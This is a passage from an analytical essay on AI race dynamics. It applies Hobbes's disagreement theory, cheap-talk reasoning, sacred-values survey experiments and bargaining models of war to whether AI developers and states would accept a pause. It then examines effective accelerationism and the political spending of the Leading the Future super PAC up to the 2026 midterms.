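On the political theorist Arash Abizadeh's reading, Hobbes would have expected the optimist and the cautious developer to fight even though they want the same things. *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (Abizadeh 2011) argues that Hobbes saw disagreement itself as the main source of war, because people read it as a sign of contempt. The cautious developer can take the optimist's estimate of 2 per cent as a charge of hysteria, and the optimist can take the cautious developer's 20 per cent as a charge of recklessness.

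Some of the best evidence for this "disagreement theory" is in *De Cive* (printed in English as *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*), which Hobbes published before *Leviathan*. He wrote that not approving of what a man says is "tacitly to accuse him of an error", and that disagreeing with him about very many things amounts to calling him a fool. Hobbes thought this was why no wars are as bitter as those between sects of one religion or factions of one state. Abizadeh (2020) argues in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* that Hobbes held the theory all his life, although by *Leviathan* he had stopped blaming war mainly on vain people who want to dominate others.

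But in the next paragraph of *De Cive*, Hobbes said that the "most frequent" reason people want to hurt each other is that they want the same thing and can't share or divide it. That sounds like scarcity, which Abizadeh denies is the primary cause of war. He could answer that the most frequent quarrels needn't be the ones that grow into wars. Still, the passage makes it hard to believe that Hobbes had only one cause in mind.

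Lloyd's theory of war requires people who value something above their lives, while Abizadeh's requires only people who are easily offended. The subject of the quarrel matters in Lloyd's theory because people will die for their salvation but not for a point of grammar. Abizadeh thinks a trivial slight can be enough. If two sects held incompatible beliefs but never mentioned them, Abizadeh's theory would predict peace, but Lloyd's would predict trouble as soon as the law required one sect to act against its faith.

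Their remedies differ too. Abizadeh's sovereign settles the meaning of controversial words, keeps disagreement out of public life, roots out subversive doctrines and magnifies the fear of death. Magnifying that fear makes sense for people whose anger has made them forget how much they want to live, but it would be useless against a martyr who already ranks her duty above her fear of death.

The disagreement theory also conflicts with models in which all the players share one description of the game. In the assurance game from Hobbes's war, each side does best by keeping the peace if the other does too. Suppose one company publicly criticizes another's safety record, and the second company's founder takes this as an insult and would get an extra 1.5 from hitting back. If the critic is peaceful, attacking her now gives him 4.5 instead of 3, compared with 4 for peace. If she is hostile, fighting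 gives him 3.5 instead of 2, compared with 1 for giving in. He therefore attacks in either case. The critic, who thinks she has issued a safety notice, reasons just as correctly from the original payoffs, so she expects peace and ends up with 1.

Schaefer and Sohn complain that most older models of Hobbes's war include only one type of player, whereas theirs includes a range. That range would help the critic if she knew that some founders take offence easily. But the players in such a model still agree about what counts as an attack, while in Abizadeh's account a sovereign is needed because people disagree about what words like "attack" mean. A modeller could give each player a separate payoff table, but would first have to find out how each one sees the situation.

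The AI debate already shows some of the contempt that Abizadeh describes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that online arguments about AI risk have begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Better evidence may not calm such a dispute if accepting it means publicly admitting that the other tribe was right.

### Cheap talk

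What developers say they value may be very weak evidence of what they do value, although asking them is the easiest way to find out. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if it requires no sacrifice from the speaker and creates no commitment. Suppose that 30 per cent of founders sincerely believe that AI is humanity's destiny, and that all of them say so. If 80 per cent of the other founders also say so, because it attracts investors and staff, only 35 per cent of the founders who say it are sincere. If saying it required enough sacrifice that only 10 per cent of the others did, the figure would be 81 per cent.

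Investors and politicians can also gain from what they say about AI: an investor who calls it unstoppable may raise the value of his shares, and a politician who calls the race a struggle for civilization may win votes. Even talk of extinction can help AI companies, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. When marketing came up in a series of interviews about AI risk, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

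Some speakers gain by sounding calm, though, so discounting every dramatic statement would be a mistake. International Business Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their beliefs in public. A listener has to work out whether each speaker gains by sounding alarmed or calm, and give more weight to statements that go against that interest.

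### Four tests of a conviction

What people do when their convictions become expensive is better evidence than what they say.

A sacrifice is evidence of conviction only if the actor isn't compensated for it. A founder who gives up a $10 million salary and raises $100 million because of the gesture has benefited from it. Even an uncompensated sacrifice may not reveal unusual values, because an optimist with ordinary values might also put his whole fortune into AI, thinking that it is almost certain to go well.

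One test is whether the actor holds to a position under threat. A profiteer gives up once he stands to lose more than he could gain. A committed person carries on, but so does someone who thinks the threat is a bluff or wants a reputation for toughness. This test comes closest to Lloyd's definition of a transcendent interest, though only if the threat is to the person's life. Few AI developers are likely to face such a threat, so there will be little direct evidence of how they would respond.

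*Does the actor refuse small risks to it?* Nobody can refuse every risk, as the problems with lexical priority showed, but the risks people accept limit how much they can value what they put at risk. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster for the sake of success can't think the disaster more than nine times as bad as the success is good. For a 1 per cent risk the limit is 99 times, and for 0.1 per cent it is 999. A developer who knowingly takes a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction doesn't treat it as infinitely bad, even if they say it is.

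This test works only if the actor believes in the risk and could avoid it by refusing. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and said in the same interviews that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. If he is right about his work, he lowers the risk by staying, so you can't infer from his job how he would weigh extinction against other things.

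*Does the actor reject compensation?* The profiteer will stop if paid enough, but someone who holds a sacred value refuses to trade it for material goods. One refusal may only be haggling, so it is stronger evidence if the actor keeps refusing as the offer rises. The kind of offer also matters. The enthusiast might turn down a billion dollars for himself but agree to stop if another company could be relied on to finish the work. This would be consistent with his conviction, since he wanted the AI to exist and it still would. A founder who refused this offer too might care mainly about being the one to build the AI, a motive Hobbes would have called glory.

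### When interest sets the probability

All this assumes that an actor's estimate of the risk doesn't depend on what he stands to gain. Hobbes thought people's opinions did depend on their interests. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he said that if a theorem about the angles of a triangle had threatened anyone's power, people would have disputed it or burned the geometry books. In *De Cive*, he also mocked the Roman statesman Cato for calling all kings beasts of prey while accepting the same conduct from his own republic.

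A motivated believer is harder to detect than someone engaged in cheap talk because he isn't lying. Suppose a founder initially puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. He then sees seven alarming results, each of which should double the odds, and seven reassuring ones, each of which should halve them. An impartial observer who began at 20 per cent would still be there. The founder gives the reassuring results full weight but finds some flaw in every alarming one, so each multiplies the odds by only 1.4. He ends at about 2 per cent, and he can defend each step that took him from the cautious developer's estimate to the optimist's.

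In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field found a pattern consistent with self-interest shaping beliefs about risk. He asked them whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But people also choose jobs that suit what they already believe, and safety researchers have a professional interest in the risk being real. Ignorance may explain some of the difference too, since the least worried experts were the least familiar with the arguments. And people in industry disagreed more strongly than safety researchers with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which we wouldn't expect if self-interest alone explained their views. Safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship,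 so these averages are weak evidence.

More evidence will do little to change the opinion of a founder who discounts half of it. Removing his financial stake might change it, although he would sincerely deny that the stake influenced him. A company could have people who own none of its shares estimate the risk, and an outsider could check whether a founder's own estimate changes after he sells his shares.

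## Threats, payments and bargains with committed opponents

A founder who discounts bad news because he owns shares may still stop if a government fines him enough. If Lloyd is right, threats of death won't stop someone who puts a duty above her own life, and money seems unlikely to stop her either. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on people in real political disputes. They described deals in which these people would give up something they held sacred, then added a payment or a threat.

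### Money for sacred land

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments run inside surveys of three groups in the West Bank and Gaza. The researchers classified participants as *moral absolutists* if they said that no benefit to their own people, however great, could justify a particular concession. The other participants also opposed the concession, but might have accepted it for a large enough benefit.

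| Group | People surveyed | What absolutists would never trade | Absolutists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish Israeli settlers | 601 | Any part of the "Land of Israel" | 46% |
| Palestinian students | 719 | The refugees' right of return, and Jerusalem | 54% |
| Palestinian refugees | 535 | The right of return | About 80% |

Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

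Each person then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal created two states, with Israel giving up 99 per cent of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States to Israel for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians gave up their right of return, which was sacred to them.

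The extra money made people who weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, much as a bargaining model predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In a second settler experiment, the extra benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without war or terrorism, which is almost exactly what Lloyd means by a narrowly prudential interest, and that offer also backfired with absolutists.

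Ginges and colleagues report the effect of the material offers in charts and significance tests, but they give odds for the symbolic concession. The concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. If 40 per cent of the students would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would lower that to 25 per cent.

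The researchers predicted that stronger incentives would backfire more, but they compared one offer with no offer, so they didn't test whether a larger sum makes things worse. A billion dollars a year was about $140 for each Israeli at the time, and a small bribe can insult people who might consider a huge one. Some questions also asked people to predict how much their own group would support violence, which is easier to answer angrily than a question about what they would do themselves.

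### Iran's nuclear programme

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to AI, because it concerns a technology that foreign governments were trying to stop with sanctions. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that some Iranians already treated the programme as sacred, although it was fairly new. The sample was only 72 people, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010).

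Dehghani, Atran and colleagues ran the larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), recruiting 1,418 Iranians online for an experiment on nuclear energy and 579 for one on nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another added new sanctions if Iran refused.

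In the energy experiment, 14 per cent of participants (193 people) said that Iran shouldn't stop the programme no matter how great the benefits. Adding money or sanctions made this group approve of the deal less and expect more public anger about it. Based on the reported tests, and assuming equal numbers read each version, approval fell by about 0.28 standard deviations and expected anger rose by about 0.40. Both effects are modest, and the evidence for the fall in approval is weak, with a p-value of 0.041 on a one-sided test, or about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test.

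Dehghani and colleagues call this the first demonstration that threats backfire, as payments do. But they combined the threat and payment versions for their main tests after finding no significant difference between them, so the evidence about sanctions alone is weaker than that claim suggests. Participants who didn't hold the programme sacred reacted about the same to all three deals. Neither $40 billion nor the threat of sanctions won them over, so something other than sacred values must explain why the incentives failed with most of the sample.

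In the weapons experiment, 13 per cent held the programme sacred, but incentives didn't backfire. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy, more than weapons, with national sovereignty and religious duty. But the group was only 75 people, so the experiment would more likely than not have missed an effect as large as the one on anger in the energy experiment. A direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in the backfire effect.

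The 14 per cent comes from a sample that doesn't represent Iran as a whole, since 83 per cent of the participants were men, three quarters had degrees and 44 per cent lived abroad. Still, even a small minority can control a government. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of the Alawites, a minority of similar size who ruled Syria at the time. The Iranians who held the programme sacred also tended to be closer to the regime. So whether the people who run a country's AI programme would refuse any deal on AI matters more than how many of its citizens would.

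None of this shows how people would respond to a real offer. Dehghani and colleagues point out that Iran expanded its uranium enrichment as sanctions tightened, but a government that wanted the programme for its own security might have done the same. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It kept its nuclear energy programme, so the deal didn't require what the committed minority had refused. A government under sanctions may therefore agree to limit a sacred project even when it won't give it up.

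The anthropologist Scott Atran, who worked on both studies, says in an article for Library of Social Science (2018) that his team has found material incentives backfiring among Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This makes the finding less likely to be a fluke of one survey. But the outcome he describes is "stated willingness" to use violence, and a test of actual conduct by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than another survey.

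### Absolute values that bend

Before these field experiments, many psychologists studied sacred values in the laboratory, mostly with American students. Ginges and colleagues say the students changed their minds so easily that some researchers called such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people say they will never compromise but do so when offered enough in return.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested this in seven small experiments. They call a value *protected* if its holder says no benefit could justify sacrificing it. In one experiment, they asked 63 people about harms such as causing a species to die out, then challenged some of them to imagine a benefit that would justify the harm. Among people challenged on half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and hardly changed on the others.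 Most of the protected values therefore remained protected after the challenge.

Small risks had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 49 people judged whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out wild plants. The table shows how often they favoured approval when the benefit was certain. The last column covers cases in which they had called the wheat acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

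| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who put avoiding the harm above any benefit, however large, would refuse in every row. These people seem to give the harm a large but finite weight, or to treat very small risks as zero. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". Baron adds in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* that protected values often occur alongside other values that rest on false beliefs, so reflection can weaken them.

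But a student who earns a few dollars for answering questions about wheat has much less at stake than a settler who may lose her home. It also matters who raises the challenge, because an enemy who offers money is trying to take something from you, unlike a psychologist who asks you to think of an exception. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that their results don't help to predict behaviour.

Both lines of research suggest that people with strong moral commitments can be open to exchanges in kind. When Baron and Leshner's participants thought of exceptions to their protected values, most were exchanges in kind, such as sacrificing one species to save several others. The settlers and refugees preferred deals in which the other side gave up something sacred over deals that paid them money. A committed AI developer might similarly refuse a billion dollars to slow down but agree if slowing down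 would save lives.

### When a threat makes things worse

A modeller can include a backfire effect by lowering the payoff from giving in to a threat. Suppose defying a demand is worth 1 more to a government than complying, and a sanction will take away 3 if it defies. Complying under threat lowers its payoff by h, because doing so is humiliating or betrays its principles. The advantage of defiance is then 1 − 3 + h.

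| Cost of surrender, h | Advantage of defiance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | The government complies |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | It defies, but less firmly than before the threat |
| 4 | 2 | It defies more firmly than before the threat |

The threat fails in the last two rows but backfires only in the last. A survey that finds more anger after a threat suggests h is large, but it doesn't show whether the government would have complied. A bigger sanction helps unless h grows with it. A government may also comply more readily if it can present the limit as its own decision, because that reduces h.

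Some sanctions work without changing anyone's mind. A fine gives a developer a reason to stop, but he can ignore it if he cares enough about continuing. If a government cuts off his supply of advanced chips, he has less computing power however strongly he believes in his mission. Evidence that committed people reject incentives is therefore of little use in predicting whether export controls will slow them down, though the controls may make them more hostile.

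### Why a deal usually exists

Besides threatening or paying each other, rivals can bargain over what they are fighting about, and by one argument they should nearly always be able to agree.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly. For example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69 or an equal division. In general, if one side wins with probability p, and war costs that side a and its opponent b, as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer to war any split that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b.

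The argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion. It doesn't assume that anyone is peaceful. If both sides are certain of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, so no split of the $100 prize will satisfy both. Two AI developers who are both sure of winning a race could have the same problem.

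Strong conviction narrows the range of possible deals but doesn't eliminate it. If one side values the prize ten times as much, relative to the costs of war, its $20 loss counts as much as $2 of the prize, so it will insist on at least $48 instead of $30. If both sides feel this way, they can still agree on any split that gives each side between $48 and $52.

A side that seems committed can also get better terms, so a cynical negotiator has a reason to act like a zealot. Fearon considers this kind of bluffing one of the main causes of war. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they gain by exaggerating both. A genuine zealot may then have to fight because her rivals assume she is bluffing.

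Fearon's argument fails, as he notes, if people value the fight itself. If each side considers fighting a duty worth $30, war is worth $60 to each after its costs, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. Lloyd's martyrs may value fighting in this way when they see compromise itself as a sin.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon allows another exception for stakes that can't be split, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. But he doubts that many stakes are truly indivisible. One state can compensate another with money or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. States can also take turns, or draw lots as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

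The sacred value experiments make the first of these solutions less promising. If a payment makes the other side angrier, it can't make up the difference, and something physically divisible becomes indivisible in practice. Fearon notes that rulers found it harder to trade territory after the rise of nationalism. He blames domestic politics more than the nature of land, but a negotiator faces the same obstacle either way.

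Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that even a truly indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, and that the real problem is getting both sides to keep it. In the $100 example, the two sides could toss a coin for the whole prize. Each would have the same even chance as in a war, but without the $20 cost, so the coin toss is worth $50 to each instead of $30. But the loser would have nothing and could still start a war worth $30 to him, so he would have a reason to break his promise. Powell compares the agreement to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if it binds the loser.

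Much of what people want from a superintelligence is divisible. Two states that build it could share medicines and income, and they could require that both approve its most important actions. Being the first to build it is harder to share, and so is the power to decide in an emergency. But the most serious difficulty, which Powell describes, is that a country that promised to share a superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore the promise once it had one.

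Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war for this reason. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the weaker side expects its chance of winning a war to rise by D if it waits. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the side that is losing ground will fight now when

D × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in a rival's chance of winning is enough to make the other side fight. If a superintelligence would raise that chance from 50 per cent to nearly 100, the other side would fight unless war destroyed more than a third of the prize. A nuclear war probably would. Sabotaging a data centre would destroy much less, so a state might be tempted to try it.

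This kind of conflict can arise without ideology, but conviction can make a peaceful solution harder. Powell's historical example is Britain before the Second World War. As its leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more certain that they would rather fight than satisfy him, so more information made war more likely. Similarly, if two AI developers each learned that the other really believed only one civilization should control the future, openness might not reassure either of them.

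Very high enmity also undermines Powell's coin toss, because he assumes that fighting leaves both sides worse off than the toss would. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the harm from fighting is the risk of disaster. On their scale, where disaster is worth 0, a fair coin toss between the two safe wins is worth −0.5 if enmity is 3. Both teams would prefer disaster to the toss, so a dangerous race also looks better to them.

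Much then depends on whether the teams can share the prize. If joint control of a safe superintelligence were worth 0.3 to each team, both would prefer it to racing and to disaster, even with an enmity of 3. Fearon says scholars wrongly assume that rational states can reach a deadlock in which no possible agreement is better than war. The Deadlock in the race model illustrates his point, since it arises because each team has only two choices. But if the teams regard sharing as a betrayal too, there may be no third choice they would accept.

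### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that states might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence without any coin toss or shared project. Their model is meant to show that, when disaster would be bad enough, self-interest will not always push a state to continue if its rival stops, contrary to what critics say.

A pause in this model is temporary. One of the states still wins in the end, but it takes complete precautions and causes no disaster. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning, so the decision depends on whether the extra chance is worth the 15 per cent risk of disaster.

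The table shows how large the cost of disaster must be, compared with the value of a safe win, for two evenly matched states. The figures come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The first row repeats the boundaries of the Trust and Safe Harmony worlds.

| Situation | Each state pauses if the other does | Each state pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
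| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but the outcome is less predictable | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

Less hostility and more uncertainty both make a pause easier. Uncertainty helps because a state gains less of an advantage from cutting corners when luck matters more.

An unequal race is harder to stop. If two evenly matched states both put the harm from disaster at 3, each will keep a pause as long as the other does. But if one falls so far behind that it has only a 12 per cent chance of winning a careful race, it does better to break the pause, because racing raises its chance to 38 per cent. An agreement could therefore collapse when the balance of power changes, even if neither state's values do. The model leaves out such a collapse because both states choose only once.

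Now suppose that one of two evenly matched states is much more hostile. The argument then fails at the claim that a state will pause if it knows that its rival will. With a 15 per cent risk of disaster, this is true only if the state's enmity is below 0.39. A state with an enmity of 0.5 would race against a rival that paused, and would win about 82 per cent of the time. The other state would then race too, unless it thought disaster was about nine times as great a loss as a safe win is a gain. So one hostile state can wreck a moratorium even if it is far from fanatical enough to prefer death to defeat.

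Greater danger makes a hostile state more willing to pause, but only up to a point:

| Risk of disaster if a racing state wins | Highest enmity at which a state will keep a mutual pause |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.01 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, taking more risk also makes a state faster, so these limits would be higher if the extra danger brought no extra speed. Evidence that superintelligence is more dangerous could persuade even some states that would rather die than lose. But in this model, no level of danger would persuade a state with an enmity above 2, because it would prefer certain disaster to a safe race with an even chance of losing.

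Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing expert warnings, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe. That poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. All this is evidence that people are worried about AI, but it doesn't show how leaders compare a disaster with a rival's victory, and the leaders' enmity depends on that comparison.

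A permanent ban might appeal to some states that would reject a temporary pause. Suppose two evenly matched states have an enmity of 3, and each values the world as it is at 0.5. With a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a race is worth about −0.43 to each. A pause that ends in a safe race is worth −0.5, so they prefer to race. A permanent ban, under which neither side ever wins, is worth 0.5, more than either. But a state that cheated while its rival kept the ban would almost certainly win, which would be worth about 0.85 to it. Neither state could therefore trust the other to keep the ban without inspections and some way of punishing cheats.

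## Accelerationist convictions

The people most likely to refuse a pause, however well designed, are those who think slowing AI down is itself morally wrong. Many of them are close to *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement that a Twitter user calling himself "Beff Jezos" announced in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* welcomed it as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, and a voice analysis supported the match, according to Neon Vagabond's *Effective accelerationism*.

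Verdon gave effective accelerationism a creed, but its name was partly a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on AI risk. "We decided to troll them a bit," he recalled in a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

### The will of the universe

The argument of Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, runs roughly as follows:

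1. Matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and use it up. Living things are matter that does this well.
2. Futures with more life and more intelligence are therefore more probable, because they use more energy.
3. Companies and markets continue the same process, since they find resources and put them to use faster than evolution can.
4. People should help the process along and not slow it down, and so follow the "will of the universe".

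The first three steps describe what tends to happen, but the fourth is a claim about what people should do, and it doesn't follow from physics. A critic in the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that when he points this out, accelerationists reply that you can't win a fight against the universe. That reply makes the doctrine pointless, because a process nobody can stop doesn't need anyone's help. If regulators can stop it, they aren't bound to lose. A reader of Verdon's notes made the moral objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

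Verdon's second argument doesn't depend on a cosmic will. He thinks competing companies discover what a technology is good for better than regulators do, and he cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. On this view, rules that make every company do the same thing slow down learning. This is a respectable case against a lot of regulation, but selection only works if there are survivors, so the argument fails where one company's mistake could kill everyone.

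### Three versions of the doctrine

Accelerationists disagree about why progress matters, and the differences decide whether any of them put something above human survival.

| Version | Why AI should go faster | What human extinction would mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare** | It is the best way to make people healthier and richer | Complete failure |
| **Duty** | Blocking it wrongs the people it would have saved | Failure, unless the duty holds whatever happens |
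| **Succession** | More intelligence is good, in whatever kind of body | Acceptable, if worthy successors survive |

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) mostly defends the first version. He begins with the poverty of nearly all human history and credits technology with ending it. But he also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented a form of murder.

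Taken literally, that is the second version. Most people think murder is wrong even when it would prevent several other deaths, so a strict duty of this kind would forbid slowing AI down even if a slowdown saved more lives than were lost through it. Andreessen probably doesn't mean this, because the reason he gives is the number of lives at stake, which could also justify slowing down. On Logan Riggs's figures, about 1 per cent of the world's people would die because of a year's delay. If hurrying by a year added two percentage points to the risk of extinction, it would therefore kill twice as many people, on average, as it saved, and by Andreessen's own standard the people hurrying would be the killers.

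Andreessen avoids this conclusion by predicting that people will always be the "masters of technology", a line that Fortune's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer* (2023) quotes. If he is right, AI adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction and any delay is a pure loss. His prediction also means he isn't hoping for AI to replace anyone.

In his notes, Verdon disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he calls himself a post-humanist. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for the succession instead of resisting it. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly fell out with Elon Musk over the same question about ten years ago. By Musk's account, Page called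 him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds. Musk competes with Google, so his story is better evidence of why he distrusted Page than of what Page believed. The distrust mattered because OpenAI's backers, including Musk, founded it partly out of fear that AI would end up in Google's hands, as Africanews reports.

Even the succession view may be milder than it sounds. In the forum discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of Verdon distinguishes accepting minds without biological bodies from accepting an AI that kills everyone. He says Verdon values consciousness and would think a world with less of it worse. In his notes, Verdon also predicts that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones. That prediction depends on an unsettled scientific question, and if it is wrong, the outcome would be a disaster by Verdon's own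 values.

The succession view is also not a transcendent interest in Lloyd's sense. Her term covers what people value above their own lives, whereas a successionist values something above the survival of the species. Someone who would die to bring a cure forward has a transcendent interest even if she wants humanity to last forever. A successionist who expects AI to replace people long after his death doesn't have to be willing to risk anything. He is still dangerous in the race model, though, because giving disaster a positive value makes a team careless even if its leader wouldn't risk his own life.

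It is hard to say how many accelerationists hold each version. One participant in the forum thread *What is up with e/acc* thinks most are apolitical people who like new technology and see a ban on AI as they would a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many talk openly about AI as humanity's successor.

### What accelerationists have paid

Andreessen and his allies have put money behind their views, mainly through Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists receipts of $50.3 million for 2025. Half came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen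 and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

The group spent at least $54 million on the November 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed's lower figure of $37.3 million covers only independent expenditures, the category for advertising and similar campaigning. About $8 million went on defeating Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary.

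These are large sums, but the donors may get their money back. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and owns part of OpenAI. If a strict federal law would cut the value of the firm's AI holdings by 10 per cent, and $50 million of donations made such a law 10 percentage points less likely, the donations would save the firm an expected 1 per cent of those holdings. They would therefore pay for themselves if the holdings were worth more than $5 billion.

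Political spending on the scale of Leading the Future's can occur without a doctrine about the destiny of intelligence, even though investors seeking only profit could let others pay and gain just as much from lighter rules. The cryptocurrency industry had no such doctrine, but its super PAC, Fairshake, which was the model for Leading the Future, spent $166 million in the same elections, about three times as much.

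Brockman came closest to being tested on whether he would hold firm under threat. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had promised the super PAC $50 million in total. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and the Brockmans withheld the second half. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which he wrote that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

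Brockman retreated because his colleagues were annoyed, which a zealot wouldn't have done. But he never claimed to be a zealot, and he had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. His retreat is also consistent with a strong commitment to AI progress, if he thought unhappy engineers would slow OpenAI down more than another $25 million would speed it up.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz had contributed $116 million to campaigns of all kinds by the election, mostly Republican ones. They kept giving even as voters turned against AI, which is some evidence that their convictions are firm. But they may have expected public opinion to recover, just as investors often hold a losing position because they expect it to recover, and wealthy donors have reasons besides AI to support Republicans.

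There is less evidence on the other two tests, refusing small risks to the cause and rejecting compensation. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), but says it wants a single national framework in place of varying state laws. Someone who treated every delay as murder would be unlikely to ask for a framework that might cause delay. The group also supported candidates who want regulation, including Ben McAdams of Utah, who called for "federal guardrails". This behavior looks like ordinary bargaining. Nobody has yet offered the donors substantial compensation for slowing down, so we don't know whether they would accept it.

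### The tech right in autumn 2026

The most politically influential accelerationists belong to what journalists call the *tech right*. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* distinguishes this group from e/acc by its concern with American dominance. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, prominent figures in the tech right held to their position. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, argued against a slowdown, and the views of David Sacks, until recently a White House adviser on AI, remained influential there. But Donald Trump's coalition had split, and his former strategist Steve Bannon appeared alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI.

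The midterms left the tech right weaker in Congress. Democrats won decisively, and in an exit poll two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and at least 41 won, but many of them had safe seats and no record on AI. Days before the vote, Newcomer's *Big Tech Defied Tradition With a Risky Bet on Trump* had already said that the industry's political bets were looking poor. Leading the Future can still hope to block laws because, as its spokesman pointed out, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

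### Why conduct doesn't settle the question

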